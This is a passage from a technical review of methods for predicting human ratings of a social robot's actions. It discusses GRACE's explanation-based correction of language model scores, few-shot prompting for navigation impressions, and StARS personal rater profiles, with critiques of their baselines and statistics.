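The language model's scores may still contribute something. All five models' scores might contain the same useful information, such as which actions are intrusive, and differ mainly in biases that the network can remove. One could test this by replacing the nine starting scores with constants, keeping the explanations and retraining the network. Doğan and colleagues don't report such a test, so we don't know how much the scores contribute.

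The paper also lacks a simpler baseline that gives each action its average human rating in every scene. This matters because the paper doesn't specify whether the correlations were calculated for each action separately or across all nine. If they were calculated across all nine, this baseline would get a good PCC without any information about the room, by predicting that drinks are usually fine and mopping usually isn't.

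There is some evidence that they did. In the later StARS study, Ozbey and colleagues calculated results for each action separately and then averaged them. A similar network trained on scene features had a PCC of 0.30 there, compared with 0.42 in the GRACE paper. The studies also divided the data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Another hint comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that adds randomness to its compressed numbers, which the researchers also trained without explanations. It produced exactly the same three results (1.23, 0.43 and 0.40) with FLAN-T5 and both Llama models. Variational autoencoders sometimes learn to ignore their input, and one that did so here would give each action a fixed score. If that happened, a table of nine numbers, one for each action, would have a PCC of about 0.43, and the best correction without explanations would improve on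 it by only 0.04. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test each action's average rating as a baseline.

The network's design doesn't seem to explain GRACE's advantage either. Ozbey and colleagues tested an autoencoder inspired by GRACE that used neither explanations nor language model scores. Its RMSE was 1.31, slightly worse than the 1.27 of an ordinary network.

All five language models date from 2024 or earlier. A 2026 model would probably start closer to people's ratings, but better starting scores made almost no difference to GRACE's final results in these tests. A newer model would improve those results only if it provided information missing from both the explanation and the older models' scores.

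### The explanation comes from the person GRACE is predicting

GRACE predicts people's ratings from the reasons they typed next to those ratings. Someone who has just given vacuuming a 1 may write that it would be dangerous, so the word "dangerous" is strong evidence about the score. In its explanation mode, the network does the reverse and predicts the reasons from the scores.

GRACE's results therefore show how well a robot could predict someone's scores after hearing their reasons. The trained network and the raw language model had to predict the scores without any information from that person, which is much harder.

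But a robot can ask people for their reasons, and one of the problems GRACE addresses is when to ask. One short answer informs nine scores, so a person who says that the robot is too close doesn't have to rate vacuuming, mopping and every kind of tray separately. People may also find it more natural to give a reason than to rate actions from 1 to 5.

But a robot that can ask for a reason can also ask "Shall I vacuum now?" The answer settles whether to take the action that matters most at that moment, and it probably helps predict the person's ratings of the other eight. It would be useful to compare a network given a person's explanation with one given their rating of a single action, testing both on the remaining actions. If the single rating worked as well, the robot wouldn't need the explanation or the language model that codes it.

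It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from people's own judgement. Four of the seven categories (the robot's direction, its working area, its distance and the crowding) are already in the robot's list of scene features. The correcting network doesn't receive that list, so an explanation such as "it's crowded" might help only by giving the network a fact the robot already had. Safety, capability and whether people are busy depend more on judgement.

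To separate information about the room from information about the person, researchers could swap explanations in the existing data between people who rated the same scene. If the father's explanation predicts the guest's ratings as well as the guest's own does, it mainly describes the room. If the predictions get much worse, the explanation carries information about the person. Training a network on both the scene features and the explanations would show whether the language model's scores add anything beyond those inputs.

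If explanations help mostly by showing what each person prefers, GRACE could predict a 2 for the father and a 5 for the guest, but it has no step for deciding what to do when both are in the room. It also doesn't store explanations. If the father says the robot shouldn't carry soup near his child, the network uses his explanation only for the current scores, and the robot has to ask again at the next party.

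### Agreement between people doesn't make the model right

The routing step relies on the language model's score being good enough when people agree. But people can all agree that mopping is inappropriate while the model gives it a 4. In scenes classed as certain, GPT-4o's uncorrected scores had a CCC of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.20 in uncertain scenes.

Its RMSE does look better in certain scenes, at 1.28 compared with 1.54. However, the researchers measure it against individual ratings, so it includes the disagreement between raters. For a starting score $s$ and $n$ ratings $h_i$ with average $\bar{h}$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

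$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s-h_i)^2 = (s-\bar{h})^2 + \sigma^2$$

Subtracting the typical variances from the squared errors gives $1.28^2 - 0.55 = 1.09$ for certain scenes and $1.54^2 - 1.28 = 1.09$ for uncertain ones. This rough estimate from published averages suggests that GPT-4o's scores were about one point away from the average rating in both. If so, the RMSE was lower in the certain scenes only because people agreed more with one another.

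GRACE's main result, an RMSE of 1.10, almost certainly comes from correcting every scene with an explanation, without this routing. If two thirds of the scenes had kept GPT-4o's raw scores, with an RMSE of 1.28, the remaining scenes, where people disagree most, would have needed an RMSE of about 0.6. Correcting every scene also fits the researchers' description of the test.

A rough calculation shows what the complete system might achieve. Suppose the classifier were perfect and the correction had an RMSE of 1.10 in uncertain scenes, which is generous because those are harder. Then

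$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}(1.28)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1.10)^2} \approx 1.22$$

That is no better than the 1.21 of the network trained on scene features, which doesn't need to ask people anything. With a classifier that is right 56% of the time, the estimate rises to about 1.24. So the published results support correcting scores with explanations, but not GRACE's rule for when to do it.

Expected disagreement is still a sensible guide to when a robot should ask for explanations, but the robot shouldn't skip correction just because it expects agreement. A better version could correct the scores in every scene without explanations, which takes no effort from people once the network is trained, and ask only in scenes where disagreement seems likely. It could also decide whether to ask separately for each action, so that the robot could go ahead with the drinks and ask about the soup.

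### What the researchers did next

Doğan and colleagues ended the GRACE paper with plans to improve the classifier and put the system on a robot. All their tests use stored ratings of simulated scenes, so nobody has yet had to answer GRACE's questions in person. We don't yet know how often people would tolerate being asked, or whether a spoken reply given before the robot acts would be as informative as a typed justification accompanying a completed set of ratings.

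Two follow-up studies from 2026 share authors with GRACE, but neither tests it on a robot or removes the language model's scores while keeping the explanations. Ozbey and colleagues replace explanations with the rater's identity. They also criticise earlier approaches, including GRACE, for not explicitly modelling that people in the same situation can prefer different actions. The criticism is fair because GRACE can respond to a difference between people only if they put it into words and one of the seven categories covers it.

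GRACE is also the source Karpinski and colleagues cite for their view that such models aren't enough on their own. Its uncorrected scores support that view for models from 2024 or earlier. Both new systems predict scores from scene data and human ratings, without using a language model score. Neither paper reports that its researchers found such scores unnecessary.

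## A few human ratings in the prompt, or many for training

GRACE and the networks trained directly on ratings learned from thousands of human judgements, but a robot new to a home might have only five. Its developers could put those five judgements, with the scenes they rate, in the language model's prompt and then ask about a new scene. This is called *in-context learning*. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect only the answer to that prompt.

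### Predicting what a follower thinks of a robot

The main test of this idea with a real robot concerns navigation. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) proposed training a predictor on people's movements so that robots wouldn't have to keep asking for ratings. Their approach used more than 200 rated episodes. In *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025) tried to use as few as four.

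A wheeled robot led passers-by through a pedestrian tunnel and an entrance corridor on a university campus. For 20 to 40 seconds at a time, it drove efficiently toward its goal, spun on the spot or drove the wrong way. It stopped now and then so that its follower could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent it had been, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. The dataset has 404 of these episodes from 69 people. Unlike the raters for MANNERS-DB, these people were with the robot in person, but they rated what it had just done rather than the appropriateness of what it might do next.

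Earlier work had found that even people struggle to predict these ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers therefore turned 4s and 5s into "yes" and 1s and 2s into "no", and dropped the 3s. That left 351 to 375 episodes for each question.

The prompt covers the eight seconds before the rating, with one reading per second. It lists the coordinates of the robot's goal, the robot, the follower and anyone else within 7.2 metres. Each example pairs such a list with the follower's rating. Accuracy fell when the researchers left out people's movements, so the model was using more than the robot's progress toward its goal.

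Zhang and colleagues chose the examples at random from people outside the test group. They balanced positive and negative answers where possible, because an uneven mix can bias a language model. They repeated each test 25 times with new examples. Every person in the test group supplied one positive and one negative episode, so guessing would be right half the time.

For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same examples used in the prompt. The table shows accuracy when the language models answered without reasoning step by step.

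| Predictor | Examples | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 67% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 4 | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| Random forest | 4 | 53% | 57% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64 | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64 | 53% | 59% | 45% |
| Random forest | 64 | 66% | 69% | 61% |

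Averaged over the three questions, Gemini with four examples did about as well as the random forest with 64. But the forest narrowed the gap as both got more examples, gaining 12 or 13 points between four and 64 while Gemini gained between two and five. On the surprise question, they were almost level at 64. The comparison stops at 64 examples, so it doesn't show which would do better with the 200 or more episodes of the earlier work.

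The examples did help Gemini. It was significantly more accurate on competence and surprise with any number of examples than with none. On clear intentions, it was significantly more accurate than with no examples only when the prompt had 16 or 32.

Adding ratings to a prompt can also make predictions worse. Llama's accuracy on intentions fell from 51% to 45% with 64 examples, which nearly reached its limit on prompt length. For Gemini, the prompt grew from about 3,000 tokens to 36,000, and the researchers suspect that this length limited the gains. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on competence from 67% to 72% with four examples, but barely helped with 64. The researchers chose fast models that a robot could use during an interaction, and newer models may make better use of long prompts.

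The test group was small, with at most 40% of the participants, or about 28 people. With two episodes each, an accuracy of 70% has a sampling error of around six points. The published standard errors of about one point measure variation between the 25 runs, which all used the same group of people. Comparisons between predictors are more reliable than the individual percentages because every predictor was tested on the same episodes, but a lead of two or three points might disappear with a different group of people.

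### Examples from the same person

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini examples from the person whose answer it had to predict.

| Examples from others | Examples from the same person | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| 0 | 4 | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 4 | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| 68 | 0 | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| 64 | 4 | 79% | 76% | 75% |

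Four examples from the same person improved accuracy about as much as 68 from strangers. Adding four examples from strangers to those four improved accuracy further, but adding 64 instead helped only slightly more.

The examples must have helped Gemini tell each person's positive episodes from their negative ones, rather than just showing it how generous a rater the person was. Each person supplied one test episode of each kind, so always predicting their usual answer would be right half the time.

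The gain may still come at least partly from the surroundings rather than personal taste, because someone's examples probably come from the same walk as their test episodes, with the same corridor and goal and similar crowds. Using examples from another person who followed the robot along that route would show how much the surroundings contribute. The researchers also didn't give the random forest any examples from the test person, so a simpler predictor might have gained as much.

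### Ratings in the prompt compared with correction

In the earlier vacuuming example, updating combined a starting score of 4.0 with three ratings averaging 2.0 to give 2.67. If developers put those three ratings in the prompt instead, the model might answer 2.1 or 3.6. Prompting involves no fitting, so developers have no variance to set and can't see afterwards how much weight the ratings received. They can compare the answers with and without the ratings, but that only measures the effect in one scene, and the same ratings might change nothing in the next.

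The wording of the examples also matters. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues found that unintuitive labels, such as "surprise = 0" for surprising behaviour, could reduce accuracy. A random forest would be unaffected, because it treats the two labels as arbitrary.

However, examples in the prompt can fix errors that a correction based only on the finished score can't. In the earlier mopping example, both scenes started with a score of 4. An example that pairs a distance of half a metre with a low rating could lead the model to lower its score for the scene with someone that close, without changing the other.

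Developers could also do both, putting some ratings in the prompt and using others to correct the resulting scores. They would need separate ratings for each job, because a model can copy answers from its prompt. Its errors on scenes whose ratings are in the prompt would therefore look smaller than its errors on new scenes.

### When the starting score is worth having

Correction makes sense only if the starting score is informative, human ratings are scarce, and the model's errors are regular enough to be learned from a few ratings.

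The more informative the score is, the more ratings it can replace. In the vacuuming example, the score counted as 1.5 ratings. That number stays the same however many people rate the scene, so the score matters less as ratings accumulate.

| Ratings of the scene | Variance, ratings alone | Variance, ratings and score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
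| 10 | 0.150 | 0.130 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 5% |

With $n$ ratings, rater variance $v_r$ and score variance $v_m$, the reduction is

$$\frac{v_r/v_m}{n + v_r/v_m}$$

A more accurate model's score stays useful as the number of human ratings grows. If the model's errors had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1.0, its score would count as six ratings. Adding the score to three ratings would cut the variance by 67%, and adding it to 30 would still cut it by 17%.

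Direct training pools ratings from similar scenes, so a home robot won't always be short of ratings, even though 30 people will never rate the same scene in one living room. If 30 people have rated vacuuming two metres from a seated adult, there is already plenty of relevant data for a new scene of that kind. This may be why correction without explanations only roughly matched direct training in the GRACE study, which used nearly all of MANNERS-DB+. The language model's score would have been more likely to help in a test with a few dozen ratings.

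When developers apply a correction to scenes that nobody has rated, it matters how regular the model's errors are. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* says that language models' judgements often diverge "systematically" from people's, and its method depends on that. Developers can detect a bias that applies everywhere from a handful of ratings, but if a model overrates mopping only in narrow hallways with a dog present, they need ratings of scenes like that.

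The more exceptions there are to the pattern in a model's errors, the more ratings it takes to learn them, and those extra ratings also make direct training more competitive. Correction therefore has its clearest advantage when a model is informative but wrong in a simple way.

### Dividing a fixed number of human answers

Researchers have compared ways of using the same human data, but on surveys and text rather than robot decisions. Most of these comparisons involve *fine-tuning*, which trains a language model further on human answers and changes its weights.

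Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had language models answer surveys in place of people to estimate the average answer across the whole group. The questions covered what someone had eaten in the past day, whether their standard of living was better than their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Without correction, the estimates from four ways of producing answers were off by 35% to 86% on average. Correction with 100 human answers reduced the error to about 3% to 5%.

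Most of that improvement probably came from the 100 people. The correction method was PPI++, and the best weights for the model's answers averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for standard of living and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the estimates were close to the plain human average.

The model's answers added as much precision as one to seven extra people on average, depending on the method, and 14 in the best combination of method and survey. Compared with ignoring the model, forcing the weight to 1 reduced precision as much as losing 32 to 43 of the 100 people. The benefit of using the model's answers shrank as the number of human answers rose from 50 to 200, as expected from the variance calculation.

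Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. They tried five splits and repeated the experiment 100 times. Bias was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Giving fine-tuning a larger share made the estimates more precise but more biased, and made the results less certain.

A robot's developers shouldn't copy that split, because the method corrects an average without changing individual answers. Even the best fine-tuned model was off by an average of 815 kilocalories when predicting a person's daily intake, and the mean intake was 1,766. The researchers recommend using all the human data for fine-tuning when the goal is the best model of individual answers. Scoring one scene is closer to that goal than to estimating an average.

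The diet survey also shows that a single shift can make estimates worse when they were already nearly right. Applying the overall correction to everyone reduced the error in men's average intake from 13.9% to 8.7%, but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### One small sample used in several ways

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that all used data from the same 74 people, taken from a South Korean survey of 1,466 people about true and false COVID-19 claims. The researchers used these data to supply examples for prompts, to correct the models' averages and to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the methods on data from the other 1,392 people.

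The measure closest to predicting one person's judgement is how well each method predicted a respondent's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Fine-tuning gave the highest correlation, 0.37, but only when the researchers added a small classifier to choose the rating. When the fine-tuned model wrote its rating as text, the correlation was 0.17. Prompts that asked about one claim at a time gave 0.31 without examples and 0.27 with five people's answers as examples. The examples did not help, unlike in the navigation study. The prompts' average error was 0.58 points, slightly smaller than the best fine-tuned model's 0.61.

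Correction again applied only to averages. People gave false claims an average accuracy rating of 2.04 on a four-point scale. When the model rated all the claims in one prompt, its average was 1.77, which correction moved to 2.12. When it rated them one at a time, its average was 2.01, and correction moved that farther from the human average, also to 2.12. Choi and colleagues call correction a "conditional tool" whose benefit depends on how the model's errors compare with the sampling error in the 74 people's ratings.

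All four prompting methods ended at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that the 74 people's answers largely determined the result. Correcting the fine-tuned models did almost nothing, because they had been trained on the same answers and could already reproduce them. Developers therefore have to divide their ratings between training and correction.

### Correction and fine-tuning on ratings of text

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) corrected individual scores, which makes it more relevant to a robot. Language models rated summaries and chatbot answers and wrote reasons for each rating. A regression then predicted the human rating from the model's score and a list of 4,096 numbers representing its reasons. For comparison, the study also fine-tuned the language model on the same human ratings. The table shows results with 859 ratings of summaries on a seven-point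 scale and 2,030 ratings of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then PCC.

| Text and model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus 7B | 6.35, 0.32 | 2.63, 0.32 | 3.62, 0.37 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.70, 0.28 | 2.70, 0.23 | 3.07, 0.23 |
| Chatbot answers, Prometheus 7B | 2.23, 0.20 | 1.43, 0.30 | 2.13, 0.34 |
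| Chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.19, 0.22 | 1.37, 0.29 | 2.16, 0.23 |

Correction had the lowest squared error every time, but the researchers note that its predictions clustered around the average rating. If the corrected scores had the right average and spread for their correlations, always guessing the average rating would have given squared errors of about 2.9 for summaries and 1.5 for chatbot answers. Correction improved on that by only 5% to 10%, and the fine-tuned models probably did worse than a constant guess. The researchers had trained them to name the exact rating, so a near miss counted as no better than any other wrong answer. Fine-tuning gave higher correlations than correction with Prometheus. With Llama, the two methods tied on summaries and correction did better on chatbot answers.

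With only 86 ratings of summaries or 203 of chatbot answers, correction had a lower squared error than the uncorrected models. Its squared error also stayed below that of fine-tuning until fine-tuning had all 8,590 ratings of summaries. Fine-tuning was better at predicting the exact rating with Prometheus, but with Llama a version of the correction stayed ahead up to about 1,700 ratings of summaries and 4,100 of chatbot answers.

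The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), describes correction as competitive with fine-tuning by TRACT, a method designed for numerical scores. This is more cautious than the 2025 paper's claim that correction could outperform fine-tuning, and TRACT is a fairer baseline.

Some methods fall between the two. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) leave a model's weights unchanged but train small adjustments to its internal activity while it rates something. Across 14 benchmarks, this raised the average rank correlation with people's scores from 0.45 to 0.58. The method trained about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning but matched people's scores slightly less well.

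Correction can also be easier to maintain. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) points out that fine-tuning has to be redone whenever the scoring instructions, the subject or the underlying model changes. A correction also needs refitting after such changes, but if only the model or the prompt is new, developers can reuse the human ratings and have the model score the same scenes again. In the summaries test, fitting the correction took less than a minute of computing, while fine-tuning took 14 minutes.

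Researchers could settle much of this with existing data by drawing sets of 10, 50 and 200 ratings from MANNERS-DB. They could use each set as examples in a prompt, to correct the language model's scores, and to train a model directly, then test all three methods on the same unseen scenes. They would also need each action's average rating as a baseline, since it might be hard to beat with only 10 ratings.

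## StARS: predicting each person's rating instead of the average

In the navigation study, four ratings from the same person helped a language model about as much as 68 ratings from other people. In July 2026, Ozbey and colleagues applied a similar idea in StARS, which uses trained networks instead of a language model. StARS learns a profile of each rater from their other ratings, then predicts the rating that person would give. Comparing it with networks that receive only the scene gives a rough idea of how much error comes from not knowing who is judging.

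### From film ratings to robot manners

StARS is based on *matrix factorisation*, a standard method for recommending films and products. For films, the ratings form a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen every film, and the software predicts the missing ratings.

The simplest prediction starts from the average rating and adjusts it for the film and the viewer. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives an example in which films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical viewer, usually gives 0.3 less, so Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. But this method ranks films in the same order for everyone. Matrix factorisation therefore also gives each viewer and each film a short list of numbers. One number might measure how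 serious a film is, and the matching number how much a viewer likes serious films. The software multiplies each of the film's numbers by the viewer's matching number and adds the results to the prediction. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, so nobody decides in advance what they mean.

StARS treats raters as viewers and scenes as films, and adds a third list for the robot's action. For rater $u$, scene $i$ and action $a$, the predicted rating is

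$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \sum_k \big[\,p_{uk}\,(q_{ik}+h_{ik}) + h_{ik}\,\big]\,r_{ak} + b_u + b_i + b$$

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| $p_u$ | What this rater cares about |
| $h_i$ | The scene, as a network summarises it from the scene features |
| $q_i$ | Anything else about the scene that shows up in people's ratings of it |
| $r_a$ | The action |
| $b_u$ | How generous the rater is overall |
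| $b_i$, $b$ | How high ratings are for this scene, and overall |

Suppose each list has two numbers. For a crowded party, $h$ is (1.0, 0.5), where the first number rises with crowding and the second rises when people are eating. For carrying warm food, $r$ is (−0.6, 0.8), so crowding lowers the score and a meal raises it. The child's father has a $p$ of (0.8, −0.2), and a guest has (−0.5, 0.6). We set $q_i$, $b_i$ and $b$ to zero to keep the example short.

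StARS measures ratings in standard deviations above or below each action's average. If warm food averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3, the predictions are as follows.

| Part of the prediction | Father | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and action | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Personal reaction to the scene | −0.56 | +0.54 |
| Overall generosity | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.06 | +0.64 |
| On the five-point scale | 1.8 | 4.0 |

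If the crowding number were 0 instead of 1, the father's score would rise to 3.2 and the guest's to 4.4. The guest is still the more generous rater, but they disagree much less because the father is mainly worried about the crowd.

### How much the personal terms helped

Ozbey and colleagues tested five kinds of network on MANNERS-DB+, with and without the extra terms. The table shows three of the five. FT-Transformer, which performed best, processes each scene feature much as a language model processes a word.

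| Network | Scene only: RMSE, PCC, CCC | With StARS: RMSE, PCC, CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.27, 0.30, 0.24 | 1.13, 0.53, 0.48 |
| Autoencoder inspired by GRACE | 1.31, 0.28, 0.24 | 1.13, 0.54, 0.49 |
| FT-Transformer | 1.26, 0.31, 0.25 | 1.09, 0.57, 0.53 |

StARS cut the squared error by 21% to 26%, and the improvement was statistically significant for every network. Switching from the worst scene-only network to the best reduced the error much less.

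Some of the gain could come from the scene terms rather than the personal ones. The researchers split the data by individual response, so the training data usually included one or two other people's ratings of a test scene. StARS can store information from those ratings in $q_i$ and $b_i$, which the scene-only networks lack. The researchers didn't test the two kinds of term separately.

The personal terms probably contributed most to StARS's accuracy, though. A predictor that knew every scene's true average rating would still correlate imperfectly with individual ratings, with a PCC of roughly the square root of the intraclass correlation for a single rater. If people agreed as much as they did in MANNERS-DB, this PCC would be 0.58 for mopping inside a circle and 0.20 for carrying drinks along an arrow. StARS averaged 0.57 over nine actions, which a scene-only predictor could reach only if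 people agreed about nearly every action as much as they did about mopping.

This also limits what correcting a language model toward the average can achieve. At a correlation of 0.20, even a model that predicted the average perfectly would explain only 4% of the variation in individual ratings of drinks.

What the personal terms capture is less clear. One rater may give lower ratings than another without objecting more to the robot's behaviour. Koren and colleagues note that overall tendencies like this explain much of the variation in typical recommendation data. Predicting these tendencies lowers the error and raises the correlations, but tells the robot little about which actions a person prefers. Testing StARS with the generosity term $b_u$ as its only personal term would show how much of the gain comes from them.

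The measures also don't test whether the robot would choose better actions, because each result covers one action at a time. To test that, the researchers would need to check how often the person also gave their highest rating to the action with the highest predicted score.

### Twelve raters with shared instructions

The second dataset is *SocNav1* (Manso, Núñez and colleagues, 2019). Twelve people in Spain looked at simple overhead drawings of a robot in a room and rated its position from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). Three of them supplied about 60% of the 9,280 ratings.

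StARS improved all six networks tested on this dataset, but the absolute gains were smaller. The best network's mean squared error fell from 0.018 to 0.013 on a 0-to-1 scale, which means its typical error fell from about 13 points out of 100 to about 11. PCC and CCC both rose from 0.92 to 0.94. The correlations had little room to improve, and the squared error fell by 18% to 30% across the six networks, about the same proportion as on MANNERS-DB+.

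The raters had less to disagree about because they had written guidelines, under which a collision with a person scored 0 and anything that blocked an interaction scored at most 20. They were also judging disturbance to people in general, so their own preferences mattered less than they would at home.

SocNav1 also suggests how much personal prediction could achieve. Three raters scored some of the scenes twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each rater's two sets of scores agreed at 0.76 to 0.84, while different raters agreed at 0.61 to 0.71. A profile can help account for the gap between those ranges, but it can't predict a person's own inconsistency. MANNERS-DB+ would need similar repeat ratings to show how much of its remaining error comes from that inconsistency.

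### What the learning curves show

Ozbey and colleagues also trained StARS on smaller fractions of the data. On both datasets, accuracy improved fastest when there was little data and levelled off as more was added. They conclude that StARS works well with sparse feedback and that a few early interactions could produce useful profiles.

The curves don't establish this, because they show only the StARS versions of the best networks. Almost any predictor improves fastest at the start, and some of the early improvement must come from learning about scenes and actions. Curves for the scene-only networks would show how many ratings each person must give before a profile helps.

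The researchers also reduced everyone's data together, whereas a household robot would more likely have thousands of ratings from other people and almost none from its new owner. Even a tenth of the SocNav1 training data contains about 60 ratings per person on average, which is a lot to ask of a new owner.

### Do explanations reveal who is judging?

With explanations and GPT-4o's scores, GRACE had an RMSE of 1.09, a PCC of 0.57 and a CCC of 0.52. The best version of StARS had almost identical figures. In GRACE's correction step, the explanation is the only input that differs between people looking at the same scene, so explanations may help partly because they reveal something about the person.

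The close match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different tests. Doğan and colleagues tested GRACE on new scenes, while StARS predicted ratings of scenes that other people had usually already rated. Even similar scene-only networks did better in the GRACE study than in the StARS study.

It is fairer to compare each system with the scene-only network from its own study. GRACE reduced the squared error by 17% on the full dataset, and StARS reduced it by 21% with an ordinary network. The gains are still similar, but they may not come from the same information. The StARS paper doesn't compare the two systems directly, because its GRACE-inspired autoencoder receives no explanations.

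A profile and an explanation should each contain information the other lacks. The father's profile can include how strictly he rates, which is hard to tell from an explanation like "the robot is too close". His explanation can mention something he noticed in this scene, which his earlier ratings couldn't reveal. The explanation also has an advantage in these tests because he typed it alongside the scores that GRACE predicts.

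MANNERS-DB+ includes both explanations and raters' identities, so researchers could train one network with profiles, one with explanations and one with both. If the network with both did no better than the one with profiles, explanations would mostly be revealing who the rater is. The network with both seems more likely to do best.

### Someone the robot has never met

StARS was tested on people whose ratings were also in its training data, which included an average of about 17 scenes per rater, with nine scores per scene. The researchers didn't test it on people with no previous ratings, such as first-time visitors. An unrelated 2026 paper with almost the same name, *STARS: From Spatiotemporal Dynamics to Social Representations in Human-Robot Interaction*, shows how to do this by splitting one of its datasets by participant, so that nobody in the test set appears in training.

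For a new person, the robot could start with the average profile of all its raters. As the person gives ratings, the robot can learn their personal terms while keeping the scene and action terms fixed. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, did this for a robot that tidies objects, with a penalty on large personal terms. If the robot learns only how generously the person rates, the calculation is the same as for a penalised shift, except that predictions for an average person replace the starting scores.

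Suppose the father's ratings average 1.2 points below those predictions, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 3. After three ratings, the robot would lower its predictions for him by 0.6 points, and after ten, by 0.92.

The choice of questions matters too. Abdo and colleagues grouped together pairs of objects that people tended to treat alike, then asked about one pair from each group. In a test with toys, 100 such questions let the software reproduce a person's whole arrangement 55% of the time. With random questions, the software needed at least 200 answers to pass 50%. If people tend to rate vacuuming and mopping alike, a household robot could ask about vacuuming and serving drinks instead of vacuuming and mopping.

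The toy results are weak evidence of how well the software would predict real strangers' ratings. The researchers expanded data from 15 people into 750 simulated users by repeatedly sampling each person's answers, so the data apparently included partial copies of the answers the software had to predict.

Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), who also worked on StARS, suggest in their framework *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* that a robot start with norms that most people share or the preferences of similar people. The robot could then interview the person or try actions and learn from the response. Trying actions is reasonable when offering a drink but not when carrying soup past a child. Guessing preferences from someone's age or background also risks stereotyping, and the researchers warn about treating people differently because of their demographics.

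A robot that learns by trial and error mostly gets feedback on the actions it takes. If it never brings warm food near the father, it won't find out that he would be happy for it to do so once his child is asleep. Ozbey and colleagues propose that a real robot could learn from corrections and interruptions, but they haven't tested StARS on one. People may also put up with something they dislike, so the robot shouldn't treat silence as approval.

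### Starting from a language model's score

StARS could also use a language model's score as its scene term, though the researchers didn't try this. In the simplest version, $s_{i,a}$ is the starting score, $c_a$ corrects the model's usual error for the action, and $b_u$ adjusts for the person:

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = s_{i,a} + c_a + b_u$$

If the model gives vacuuming a 4.0 but usually overrates it by 0.8, and the father rates things 0.6 lower than most people, his predicted score is 2.6. In a room unlike any that people have rated, the robot could still use the model's score for the scene and adjust it for his strictness. Huang and colleagues point out that profiles are hard to combine with language models because profiles are lists of numbers and the models work with text. Adding the personal terms after the model scores the scene avoids that problem, but the model then can't use the profile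 when it interprets the scene.

This approach could also help with actions that nobody has rated, for which StARS has no list $r_a$. Abdo and colleagues faced a similar problem with new objects. They made a first guess from the categories in online shops, then corrected it using the gaps between such guesses and the person's known preferences for similar objects. This method chose the right box for new toys 83% of the time, but it failed for a flashlight, which didn't resemble any other toy in the shops' categories.

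Suppose the language model gives watering the plants a 4.0. The father rated mopping 1.5 points below the model's score and carrying drinks 0.3 below. If watering has a similarity of 0.8 to mopping and 0.4 to carrying drinks, his predicted score is

$$4.0 - \frac{0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3}{0.8+0.4} = 2.9$$

### Several people in one room

Personal scores don't determine what the robot should do when people disagree. In the party example, the father's score for warm food is 1.8 and the guest's is 4.0, which average 2.9. A robot that requires an average of at least 3 would stay in the kitchen. If a second guest with the same preferences arrived, the average would rise to 3.3 and the robot would go ahead, although the child would be no safer.

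The robot could instead use the lowest score in the room. This protects the father, but it also lets one person stop the robot from serving drinks to everyone else. Strict raters would get their way more often because they use lower numbers. The rule should probably depend on the possible harm, so that one serious objection stops the robot from serving hot soup, while the average score decides whether it serves drinks. The robot could also look for something both people accept, such as serving the food after the child has left the room.

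To use profiles, the robot has to identify who is present and who is reacting. Koren and colleagues mention that different members of a household may use the same account, and a robot could similarly record a guest's approval in the father's profile. Huang and colleagues add that people may not want others in their home to learn their preferences. If the robot tells the guests that it is keeping the soup in the kitchen because the father objects, it reveals his preference.

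## When several actions are acceptable: people and models compared

An appropriateness score rates one action at a time, but a robot usually has to choose between several. If people find three actions acceptable but disagree about which is best, it isn't obvious which of their judgements to correct the scores toward. *InterSocialBench*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers at the company Xdream Robotics, records both what people accept and what they want most, so its data can be used to study this question.

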